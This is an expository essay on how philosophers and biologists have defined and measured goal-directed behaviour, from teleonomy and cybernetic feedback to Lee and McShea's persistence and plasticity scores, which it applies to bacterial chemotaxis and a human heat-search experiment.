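# Measuring purposeful behaviour in living and artificial systems

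## Purpose, goal and function: what a measure has to capture

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. For example, a person might explain a heart by saying that it pumps blood, or a walk by saying that the walker wants bread. The word can also mean the property these explanations seem to identify, which is being directed at an end. Goal-directedness is a narrower term for the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on reaching or keeping some state. People attribute it to bacteria, each other, thermostats and now AI models, and it is far from clear that they mean the same thing each time.

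Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century trying to define goal-directedness by finding conditions that all goal-directed systems meet and nothing else does. They never agreed on a definition. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) proposed measuring goal-directedness first and defining it later. A biologist can then compare two species, or one species under two conditions, before anyone has settled what goal-directedness is, though whether this works depends on what the measure captures.

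### Five cases

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is nudged, it returns to the bottom.

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. Lee and McShea treat the temperature's rise and fall along a scale as movement too, even though nothing travels anywhere.

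A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a ship. If a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its runs last longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on average the cell drifts up the gradient.

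People can search for things they cannot see, such as a light switch in a dark room, and for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler used searches for nonexistent things to argue against theories that require a goal to send out signals that guide the seeker, since a nonexistent goal cannot send any.

The first four cases, and the fifth when there is a switch to find, share two features. The system tends to move back towards its end state after a disturbance pushes it off course, and it gets there from many starting points. The literature calls these features persistence and plasticity. Yet almost everyone calls the person goal-directed, and hardly anyone says so of the ball. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another, whereas in the torpedo a change in the angle of the sound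 sets off coordinated changes that end at the rudder. If a measure gives the ball and the torpedo the same score, either it fails to capture a relevant difference in their behaviour or the difference lies elsewhere.

### Goals, functions and the purposes of users

A goal is a state that a system pursues, while a function is what a part or trait is for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers: it makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is. Only activities and processes, or the organisms that carry them out, can have goals. Sometimes a behaviour's function and goal are the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance.

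A behaviour's goal can also differ from its function. The standard example is the daily movement of freshwater plankton up and down in the water. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can establish with lamps, while its function is to secure a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely the avoidance of predators, but he accepts Wright's main point that a behaviour may aim at one thing and owe its evolutionary success to something correlated with it. He rejects Wright's further suggestion that the function might be a later consequence of the goal. If reaching the goal causes the benefit, then reaching the goal is itself beneficial, and the choice of which link in the chain to call "the" function is partly a matter of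 convention. An experimenter who tracks the plankton under lamps can therefore measure how they respond to light without learning whether the movement protects them from predators.

"Function" is ambiguous in another way. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1992) notes that biologists use the word both for what a part does and for the role this plays in the animal's life. A rabbit's legs let it move, and it may move to escape a fox or to find a mate. Mayr avoided using "function" for the role in the animal's life.

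A tool can also serve a purpose that belongs to its maker or user. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a paper that helped found the study of control in animals and machines, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun's owner can use it for a definite aim or fire it at random. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because seeking the target is part of how it works.

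A thermostat involves all three notions. The set temperature is its goal, registering the temperature is the function of its sensor, and the owner's purpose may be to stop the pipes from freezing. A record of the room's temperature could reveal the setting but not the owner's purpose.

### Why purpose fell out of favour

Explaining behaviour by its goal raises an old difficulty about time. The person in the dark finds the switch at the end of the search, so finding it cannot have started the search. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had a bad name mainly because its definition had come to imply a cause later than its effect. In the human case the difficulty is easily answered, because the person is moved by a present intention to find the switch. The same answer cannot be given for a bacterium unless one credits it with intentions.

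In biology, purpose was also associated with discredited theories. The philosopher Henri Bergson explained evolution by an *élan vital*, a life force, and supporters of orthogenesis held that an inner drive makes lineages evolve in a fixed direction. Mayr recounts that orthogenesis collapsed because closer study of the fossils showed no perfectly straight trends, and nobody could find a genetic mechanism that would produce them. By the 1940s, on his account, no competent biologist still believed that evolution as a whole was heading for a goal. Darwin had already supplied another explanation for well-adapted organs. Individuals vary, some variants survive better, and this process fits organs to their uses without anything aiming at that result beforehand.

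Biologists continued to say that a turtle swims ashore in order to lay her eggs. Many philosophers wanted to remove such sentences from biology. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, replied that biology cannot do without them, and that natural selection, a mechanical process, explains the end-directed structures they describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, opinion is still divided over whether Darwin gave biologists a way to eliminate teleology or a natural basis for keeping it.

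### Teleonomy, and Mayr's two kinds of ending

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomy" to describe the observable end-directedness of living things without implying that the end causes the behaviour. He defined it loosely, and later authors used it for several different things. Mayr gave it a stricter sense by distinguishing two kinds of process that reach an end point.

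He called the first kind teleomatic. Hot iron cools until it reaches the temperature of its surroundings, a dropped stone falls until it hits the ground, and a river runs to the sea. Natural laws and external conditions fully explain each of these processes. Such a process has an endpoint but no goal, so the question "what for?" does not apply.

A teleonomic process, by contrast, gets its direction from a program, which Mayr defined as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the process begins. This is how Mayr resolves the difficulty about time, since the bird's destination lies in the future but the instructions for getting there are already in the bird. Closed programs have every instruction in the DNA, while open programs also take in information during life. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency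 to follow a parent and learns from experience which object to follow.

The ball in the bowl is then teleomatic and the bacterium teleonomic, which matches most people's intuitions. Machines are harder to classify. Mayr at first counted artefacts as teleonomic, with loaded dice as his example, but by 1992 he had decided that they are "only analogs" of teleonomic systems. This is hard to reconcile with his claims in the same article that the programs of biologists and those of information theorists are strictly equivalent, and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. A torpedo with an onboard guidance computer would then seem to be teleonomic.

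Critics attacked the idea of a program itself. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed behaviour, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Mayr counted some reflexes as teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye, but suspected that the knee jerk is a by-product of how certain nerves work. Nagel also pointed out that observers judge a process to be goal-directed without seeing its program. Okasha finds this unconvincing because how people recognise a thing is a separate matter from what makes it that thing. He objects instead that genes respond to their surroundings at every step, so calling the genome a set of instructions is at best a metaphor. He would look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If goal-directed processes share no such state, he concludes, they do not form a natural kind, and they may seem unified because people habitually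 see intentions everywhere.

Mayr and Okasha both hold that the ball and the bacterium differ in something internal, which a recording of their movements does not show. A purely behavioural measure therefore cannot settle their dispute, though it can quantify how strongly a system tends towards a given state.

### What a measure has to fix

Even that more modest task requires choices before the first observation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable for agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal.

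One choice is where to draw the system boundary, which separates the system from its surroundings. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat, the system only opens and closes a switch. If it also includes the heater, the system's output is heat, and if it includes the whole house, temperature regulation happens inside the system. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.

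A measure also needs a candidate goal, the outcome against which it scores behaviour. If the goal is left open, the measure is uninformative, because some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits every behaviour.

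A chance baseline is what a system acting at random would do in the same surroundings. Lee and McShea point out that bacteria near the rim of a dish tend to move towards the middle whether or not there is food there, because the rim blocks the other directions. An observer who didn't correct for this would mistake the rim's effect for food-seeking.

The last choice is a scale for both the observations and the result. The hand in the dark may move away from the switch over one second but reach it within a minute, so the score depends on the length of a "move". The result needs a defined zero and maximum. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence puts zero at chance and the maximum at a system that always moves towards its goal. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, because they think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

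### The mathematical terms, with a coin

Later measures use a few terms from decision theory and information theory, which an example with a coin is enough to explain. A fair coin is tossed onto a table, and a small machine looks at it and can either turn it over or leave it alone.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One policy for the machine is to turn the coin whenever it shows tails and leave it whenever it shows heads. Another is to turn it half the time, whatever it shows. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked higher, and an observer predicts what the system will do by supposing that it acts to raise this number. Here the function might assign 1 if the coin ends up heads and 0 if it ends up tails.

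Entropy measures the uncertainty in a variable. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one bit equal to about 0.693 nats. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right, and a two-headed coin has zero.

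Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that nine times in ten the machine makes the move that leaves heads showing. Over many tosses it turns the coin half the time, so its action, taken alone, has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who has seen the coin, the remaining uncertainty about the action is 0.469 bits. The mutual information between the face and the action is the difference, 0.531 bits.

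| Policy | Average utility (heads = 1) | Mutual information between face and action |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves heads showing | 1 | 1 bit (0.693 nats) |
| Leaves heads showing nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) |
| Turns the coin at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always leaves tails showing | 0 | 1 bit (0.693 nats) |

The top and bottom rows have the same mutual information, which measures how closely the machine's action depends on what it sees but not the direction in which the action pushes. Average utility reflects the direction, but only relative to a goal the observer has chosen, and a machine that wins by luck or by the design of the table would score just as well.

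Any number built from these parts raises three questions. What can an observer compute from a system's behaviour, and with what data? Does the result belong to the system as a whole, somewhat as temperature belongs to a gas and not to any of its molecules? And what does it leave out about the history that gives a heart its function, or about what it is like for a person to want the light on?

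## Purpose as correction after disturbance

From the 1940s onwards, several authors tried to define purpose so that it covered both a person who intends to find a light switch and a torpedo, which intends nothing. They referred only to what a system does and how its parts affect one another, and they shared the idea that a purposeful system corrects itself after a disturbance. If they were right, purpose is an ordinary causal fact that an investigator can establish without asking what the system wants.

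### Steering by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues reached their definition by dividing behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition, and random otherwise. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological", in their narrow sense, if it is controlled by negative feedback, so that the gap between the object's present state and the goal determines what the object does next to shrink that gap.

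If the ship lies to the left of the torpedo's heading, the sound is stronger on the left, so the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equal on both sides, and then the torpedo straightens. If the torpedo responds too strongly, it overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the torpedo may miss the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, who spill water when they lift a glass to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

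Fast movements are hard to fit to the definition. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the strike by sight once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if a signal received before the movement counts as feedback, since the snake has to see the frog before it strikes. On that reading, a machine that locates its target once and then fires without further information also has feedback.

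They also meant to study objects purely through inputs and outputs, leaving internal structure aside. But whether feedback controls a movement depends on what causes the movement, and watching is often not enough to find that out. An investigator would have to interfere, for example by playing a recording of the ship's engines from somewhere else to see whether the torpedo follows the sound.

### Matching, variety and compensation

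Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a definition that does not mention signals from the goal. It has four steps:

1. At some earlier moment, a circumstance could have taken any of several values. For the torpedo, this is the ship's position a few seconds ago.
2. That circumstance affects the surroundings now. Where the ship was helps to determine where it is.
3. It also affects the system's action now. The sound from the earlier position sets the rudder.
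4. Only certain pairings of action and surroundings lead to the goal, and each value of the earlier circumstance produces one of those pairings.

If the ship can be to the left, ahead or to the right, and the rudder can point left, straight or right, there are nine possible pairings, three of which lead to a hit. A working torpedo produces one of those three wherever the ship is. A torpedo with its rudder jammed straight hits only when the ship happens to be ahead, and its track may then look exactly like a working torpedo's. Sommerhoff's condition therefore depends on what would have happened if the ship had been elsewhere, which a single run cannot show.

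The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, writing in 1947 and 1953, required only that a system would reach the goal under a variety of circumstances, regardless of how it did so. The torpedo passes this test because it would reach the ship from many launch points and through many currents.

Nagel thought it did matter. He kept plasticity and persistence and added a requirement about the system's parts: the variables that govern the system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His main example was the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change the rate at which they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change the rate at which they release water into it. In the torpedo, the current's push and the rudder's angle meet Nagel's requirement. An engineer who disconnects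 the rudder can set it to any angle in any current. Only the guidance system makes the torpedo turn right when the current pushes it left.

### The ball in the bowl

The ball passes Braithwaite's test because it reaches the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it because a ball rolling downhill supplies none of its own energy. But they also count a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only controls energy that stays in the air. A gull soaring home to its nest would then have no purpose on the way. The same would be true of a sailing boat zigzagging into the wind, although *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) uses such a boat as an example of goal-directed behaviour, in contrast to a blown leaf.

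Nagel's requirement was supposed to exclude the ball because the force that returns it is not independent of its displacement. At any given displacement, gravity and the slope fix that force. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau finds that each version of the requirement he tries includes the wrong systems or excludes the right ones. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length while gravity pulls on the bob. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes. If those forces must also coordinate, the bob fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood. If the disturbance must be independent of the correction, no working system passes, because a working system keeps the two in balance.

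Nagel's last version allowed for this by requiring that disturbance and correction be independent except where the system itself links them. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl, since nothing pushes a displaced ball back if the bowl is shattered. One could even turn the bowl over, so that the ball rolls away from the centre, much as a torpedo with crossed wires would steer away from the ship.

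Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, defends plasticity and persistence without any extra condition by denying that the ball is persistent. If there are barriers on the inside of the bowl, the ball gets stuck behind them, whereas a hungry rat in a maze finds another route or climbs over. Barriers reveal a difference that nudging the ball does not, but they do not draw a sharp line. A ball will roll round a peg, and a torpedo will run into a sandbank that lies between it and the ship. Rat, torpedo and ball each get past some obstacles and not others, so whether each counts as persistent depends on which obstacles the investigator chooses.

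Bedau argues, more radically, that a marble in an ordinary bowl is not goal-directed because nothing benefits from its movement, and that adding variables or complexity would not provide a beneficiary. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as it would in a bowl on a kitchen table, but its movement now benefits the creature, so the organ is part of a goal-directed system. Kodaj objects that a man can set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no reason at all, which is goal-directed but does nobody any good. Bedau allows for goals that someone merely believes to be valuable, but the man need not believe even that. The objection counts against value as a general requirement for goals, but not against Bedau's point that the marble moves the same way in both settings, so measuring its movement alone could not distinguish them.

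### A chemical buffer

A buffer is a solution that resists changes in acidity. A litre of water containing 0.1 moles each of acetic acid and acetate has a pH of 4.76, where a lower pH means more acidic. Adding 0.01 moles of strong acid lowers the pH only to about 4.67, because the acetate takes up most of the added hydrogen ions. The same amount of acid lowers the pH of a litre of pure water from 7 to 2.

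Few people would say that an acetate buffer is trying to stay at pH 4.76. It still passes Braithwaite's test if ending up close to the goal counts as reaching it. Defining persistence as a full return to the original state would exclude the buffer, but it would also exclude a simple Watt governor, which lets the engine settle at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. Requiring two independent restoring processes would not exclude the buffer, because its acetate absorbs added acid and its acetic acid neutralises added alkali.

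Nagel could argue that the buffer isn't purposeful because the laws of chemistry tie its response to the dose, whereas only an engineer's linkage ties the engine to the governor. But someone had to put the acetate in the water, and without it the resistance disappears. Rosenblueth and colleagues have a better argument, that the buffer contains no separate signal of the error. The acetate removes the same hydrogen ions that make up the disturbance. A thermostat, by contrast, has a sensor, and an investigator can turn off the heater in a cold room by warming that sensor with a thumb. This argument excludes the buffer from purposeful systems as long as "signal" means something that can differ from the quantity it tracks.

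### Goals that nobody can reach

Scheffler's objection about the Holy Grail is most serious for Rosenblueth and colleagues, because they wrote that reaching a goal requires "some signals from the goal". It is also a problem for the other definitions, because if the Grail doesn't exist, no pairing of action and surroundings leads to it, and neither does any variety of circumstances.

One defence is to drop the idea that the goal sends the signal. A thermostat's signal comes from the current air temperature, which the device compares with a setting, so it can turn on the heater even when nothing in the room is at the set temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe feedback as control by the difference between an object's present state and its final state. A knight could likewise compare each cup he finds with a description of the Grail and ride on if it does not match. But he would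 learn only that he had not found the Grail, not whether he was getting closer, so he would not know which way to ride. The comparison also requires a description stored somewhere in the knight, which the behavioural definitions were supposed to do without.

The other defence is that the knight would take the Grail if it were in the next chapel. This suits Sommerhoff and Braithwaite, whose conditions already concern what would happen in other circumstances. Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, warns that definitions of this form are hard to keep free of counterexamples without making them circular or trivial. A knight who would fall ill on the chapel steps still seeks the Grail, so the definition needs an exception. Adding "unless something stopped him" makes it trivial, because anyone would then meet it, while adding "unless something interfered with his pursuit" makes it circular,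 because it assumes that we already know what pursuit is.

Some goals cannot be achieved under any circumstances. Douglas Ehring argued in 1984 that Nagel's account cannot handle such goals because, as Lee and McShea explain, it requires the system to be able to find the combination of variables that achieves the goal. For example, a geometer might try to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 to be impossible.

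One defence of Nagel is that her real goal is to get closer, which she can always do. But then she has the same goal as a draughtsman who is content with a good approximation, even though she keeps going after he would stop. Another defence is to limit the theory to systems that do not represent their goals. This is reasonable for bacteria and boilers, but it means giving up on a single definition that covers both people and torpedoes.

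### Goals as attractors

A later proposal borrows from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system can enter but not leave. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium. Plasticity then follows because the system reaches the attractor from any starting state in the basin, and persistence follows because it returns to the attractor after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin.

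The bottom of a bowl is also an attractor for a ball, so the words "far from equilibrium" are needed to distinguish goal-directed systems from stable ones. According to *Goal-directedness*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, a stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system must keep intervening to hold a state that would not otherwise last.

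A heated room shows what the extra words add. Suppose that the heater's output is proportional to how far the room's temperature *T* falls short of the setting. Then

d*T*/d*t* = −*a*(*T* − *T*out) + *g*(*T*set − *T*),

where *T*out is the temperature outside, *a* is the rate at which heat leaks out and *g* is the strength of the heater's response. The temperature stops changing at *T*\* = (*aT*out + *gT*set)/(*a* + *g*). If *a* is 1, *g* is 9, the setting is 20 degrees and it is freezing outside, the room settles at 18 degrees.

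The first equation is equivalent to d*T*/d*t* = −(*a* + *g*)(*T* − *T*\*). A marble sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl obeys an equation of the same form, d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*, where *x* is its distance from the bottom and *k* is a constant. A graph of the room warming up after someone has opened a window could also be a graph of the marble's approach to the bottom. Unlike the marble, which needs no energy to stay at the bottom, the room needs fuel to stay at 18 degrees.

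The proposal excludes the ball because its criteria cover energy as well as movement, but it still includes the whirlpool over a bath drain and the pendulum clock. The whirlpool lasts only while water flows through it and re-forms after a hand passes through, but Bedau mentions it as something that plainly has no interests of its own. The clock's falling weight supplies energy, and the pendulum's swing returns to its usual width after a nudge, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the clock as an example of a machine without a purpose.

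Busseniers and colleagues add that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, and that its parts must work together. Including "or appear to" makes the first requirement depend again on an observer's interpretation, which the mathematics was meant to replace. Busseniers and colleagues also say that a goal lowers entropy because it makes some states more probable than others, but a bowl does the same for the positions of a ball inside it.

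The knight's search for the Grail is also hard to explain on this account, because a state he never enters cannot be an attractor of his actual behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead treat goals as transient attractors in an organism's field of sensing and moving. This at least fits an animal that stops looking for food once it has eaten.

### From a yes or no to a degree

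As stated, all these definitions give a yes or a no, but several involve matters of degree. Kodaj requires a "wide variety" of starting points and "moderate" disturbances. Sommerhoff's earlier circumstance may range over three values or three thousand. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a paper from a workshop on goal-directed behaviour, explicitly describes goals as graded. To measure any of this numerically, an investigator has to settle several things that a yes-or-no definition can leave vague.

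Counting starting points is not enough to measure plasticity because, as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976, almost any process can look plastic if its beginnings are described finely enough. For example, a defective rat that finds food from only one spot also finds it from any number of spots that differ by a molecule. Kodaj replies that beginnings and ends must be described at the same level of detail. A measure needs something more definite, such as a distance between starting points or a probability for each.

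The goal has to be distinguishable from whatever accompanies it. Scheffler noted that if one event always accompanies another, a system that is plastic and persistent towards one is also plastic and persistent towards the other. If a rat always defecates after feeding, feeding and defecating would score equally well as its goal. Kodaj proposes telling them apart by preventing defecation and seeing whether the rat still eats.

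Another measure is the size of the correction. In the heated room, a ten-degree drop outside lowers the resting temperature by only one degree, so a tenth of the disturbance remains. This fraction can depend heavily on the scale used. The buffer's change in pH is about 1.7 per cent of the change in pure water, but its change in hydrogen ion concentration is about 0.04 per cent of that in pure water.

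The ball returns fully to its original position after a nudge, so a scale that measured only correction would rank it above the heated room. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd will need evidence about energy or mechanism, as well as a record of how each system returns after a disturbance.

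## Measuring pursuit of a goal against chance

A system that pursues a goal should reach it more often, or by a shorter route, than one that moves at random. Most of the difficulty in measuring this difference comes from the chance baseline.

### Persistence

Lee and McShea measure persistence by cutting a recorded path into moves and counting the "good" ones, which end nearer the goal than they began. Suppose that *G* of *N* moves are good, and let *R* be the share of good moves expected by chance. Persistence is then

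*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*).

The score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, so it is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect record.

If 60 of a piece's 100 moves on an open line lead towards the goal, *P* is 0.1/0.5, or 0.20, because half of all random moves would also lead towards it and *R* is therefore 0.5. At the edge of a grid, where only one of three possible moves leads closer, *R* is 0.33 and the same record gives a *P* of 0.27/0.67, or about 0.40. *P* is higher at the edge because the record is harder to achieve there by luck. In a corner opposite the goal, every available move leads closer, so *R* is 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and no behaviour could reveal a preference.

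*R* must also account for any other influence the observer wants to ignore. If a magnetic field pulls on a bacterium swimming towards food, the observer must work out how often the magnetic pull alone would carry it towards the food. If the bacterium seeks both food and light, an observer studying one must include the effect of the other in *R*. Conditions also vary from place to place, so Lee and McShea calculate a separate score for each region with roughly uniform conditions. Their example is a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a field, who can smell it only from within ten metres. An average over the whole field would mix moves guided by smell with unguided moves.

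The formula does not require anyone to disturb the system. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only moves the system to a new place. What matters is whether it heads for the goal from there, and an observer can check that at any point on any path. This makes the measure easy to apply to existing recordings, but it loses the evidence that disturbing the system would provide. For example, the torpedo with the jammed rudder scores 1 if every recorded launch happened to point it at a stationary ship.

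The length of time counted as one move can change the score a great deal. Suppose a walker on a line takes a step of fixed length every half second, and 52 per cent of its steps are towards the goal. If each step counts as a move, its persistence is 0.04. An observer who checks only every 50 seconds will find the walker nearer the goal than at the previous check about 65 per cent of the time, which gives a persistence of about 0.3. The score rises because over 100 steps the random movements largely cancel while the small bias adds up.

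### Plasticity

Nagel and Sommerhoff asked whether a system could reach its goal from a variety of starting points. On an unbounded line or plane, even a random wanderer gets there eventually, so Lee and McShea ask how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows. They group the paths by starting distance, take the median path length in each group and fit a straight line to the medians. If the line has slope *S*, plasticity is

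*Q* = 1/*S*.

A system that always heads straight for the goal travels one extra metre for each extra metre of starting distance, so it scores 1. A system that travels four extra metres instead scores 0.25. Lee and McShea use medians because a path can be any amount longer than the starting distance but never shorter, so a few very long paths would dominate an average. They compare the system with a perfect one rather than with a random walker, whose path lengths vary too much to give a stable slope.

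Their instructions make the line pass through zero. Without this constraint, a system that always made a pointless 100-metre detour and then headed straight for the goal would have a slope of exactly 1.

Persistence can be high when plasticity is low, and the reverse. Lee and McShea imagine one person who keeps at a task inefficiently and another who rarely thinks about it but makes great progress when she does. As a numerical example, suppose that each of the first person's moves covers ten centimetres but brings him only one centimetre nearer the goal. His persistence is 1 and his plasticity is 0.1. The second person repeatedly makes ten aimless one-centimetre moves and then strides ten metres straight towards the goal. On average, six of her eleven moves bring her nearer, so her persistence is only 0.09, but her plasticity is about 0.99 because her path is barely longer than a straight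 line.

But the two measures nearly coincide for a walker on a line with equal steps and a constant bias. Each step gains *P* units on average, so a walker that starts *d* units away travels *d*/*P* units on average before it arrives. If plasticity used averages instead of medians, it would equal persistence.

### Bacteria in a channel

Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik, of the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, gave Lee and McShea recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel. One end of the channel opened onto a reservoir of a chemical that attracts the cells but that they cannot feed on. The other end opened onto a reservoir without the chemical, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. Lee and McShea ignored sideways movement, noted each cell's position every half second and discarded tracks shorter than two seconds. Because nothing blocked the cells along the channel's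 length, Lee and McShea set *R* at 0.5.

Lee and McShea divided the channel, 1,022 units long, into bands of 100 units, with a narrow one left over. Between 500 and 600 units from the high end, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were good, which is a persistence of 0.045. All nine bands between 100 and 1,000 had values from about 0.03 to 0.05. The band nearest the high concentration had a value of roughly zero and the narrow one at the other end had 0.157, which they attributed to tracks cut short at the edges of the recording.

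A bias of 0.04 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the 26,000 moves were independent, the standard error would be about 0.006. The real uncertainty is larger because a cell keeps its direction during a run, so successive moves are not independent. However, the bias is in the same direction in all nine bands.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea set an arbitrary finishing line at 300 units and examined cells that started up to 100 units short of it. The median path grew by 1.401 units for each unit of distance between the start and the line, giving a plasticity of 0.714. With the finishing line at 100 units, the median path grew by 1.994 units per unit of distance, and plasticity was 0.502.

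These figures come only from cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. This flattens the slope and raises the plasticity, because a cell that starts far away and wanders is more likely to run out of time than one that starts nearby and wanders, so long paths are missing mainly from the distant groups. Lee and McShea acknowledge the restriction but see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope.

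As an extreme case, suppose that the camera follows each cell just long enough for it to swim 200 units. A cell that starts 190 units from its goal and reaches it must have swum between 190 and 200 units, while one that starts 10 units away and reaches it could have swum anything from 10 to 200. A line through zero fitted to these two groups has a slope of at most 1.11, so plasticity is at least 0.9 even if the cells swim at random.

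The persistence scores suggest that something similar happened in the real data. A walker with equal steps and a persistence of 0.04 would travel an average of 25 units for each unit of starting distance, but the fitted lines rise by only 1.4 and 2.0. Part of the gap arises because medians are less affected than means by the longest paths. Cells' longer runs up the gradient may also contribute, but the missing cells probably explain much of the gap.

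### A finger on a warm plate

In Lee and McShea's other demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden beneath a metal plate marked with a 17 by 9 grid. The source was in a new place for each of 40 runs. He started each run at the centre and slid one finger along the grid lines, about 2.5 centimetres per step, until he found the source.

Between one and two steps from the source, 89 of 136 moves were good, or 65 per cent. The grid and its edges made good moves scarcer than on an open line. *R* averaged 0.38, so persistence was 0.44. Assuming an *R* of 0.5 would have given 0.31. Over distances up to 12 steps, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Beyond that, there were too few moves to be informative, and the perfect score in the most distant band was based on only two moves.

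On average, the subject first noticed the heat about four steps from the source. His persistence was clearly higher within that range, but it was also above zero outside it, where he had no heat to guide him. Lee and McShea explain that he tended to steer away from the edges and towards parts of the plate he had not yet tried, and they regard this as a bias that *R* should have accounted for. One could also call it good searching, because a person who works through the untried parts of a plate is pursuing the hidden source as sensibly as he can. If the baseline included this strategy, the strategy would not count towards his persistence.

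The path lengthened by 5.673 steps for each unit of starting distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.176.

### Why the bacterium does not win

The bacterium appears less persistent than the person but three or four times as plastic. Lee and McShea give this result little weight because the two tasks were so different. The cells swam inside the gradient throughout, whereas the person could feel nothing until his finger was close to the source. A fair comparison would need tasks that engage the two species in similar ways. Immersing a person in the bacterium's gradient would not work, because the person would be occupied with staying afloat.

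The calculations also favoured the bacterium. All 40 of the person's runs continued until he found the source, so every long path counted. His starting distance was measured in a straight line, but his path had to follow the grid. If the source lay diagonally from the centre, even someone who knew exactly where to go would travel 1.41 times the straight-line distance and have a plasticity of 0.707, which is below the bacterium's higher score of 0.714.

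Lee and McShea also cite the contrast between the two demonstrations as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. But the demonstrations differed in many other ways, so Lee and McShea's example of two imagined people supports the claim better than the data do.

### Directing fields and the ball

Both measures belong to a wider theory, although they do not depend on it. McShea holds that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure that guides it, which he calls a field. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for the person groping for a light switch, it is the surface of the wall. McShea and Babcock (2024) explain in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that because the field is present wherever the thing starts or strays, it can guide the thing from different starting points and steer it back when it strays. On this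 account, the goal does not have to act from the future, because the field is already present around the thing.

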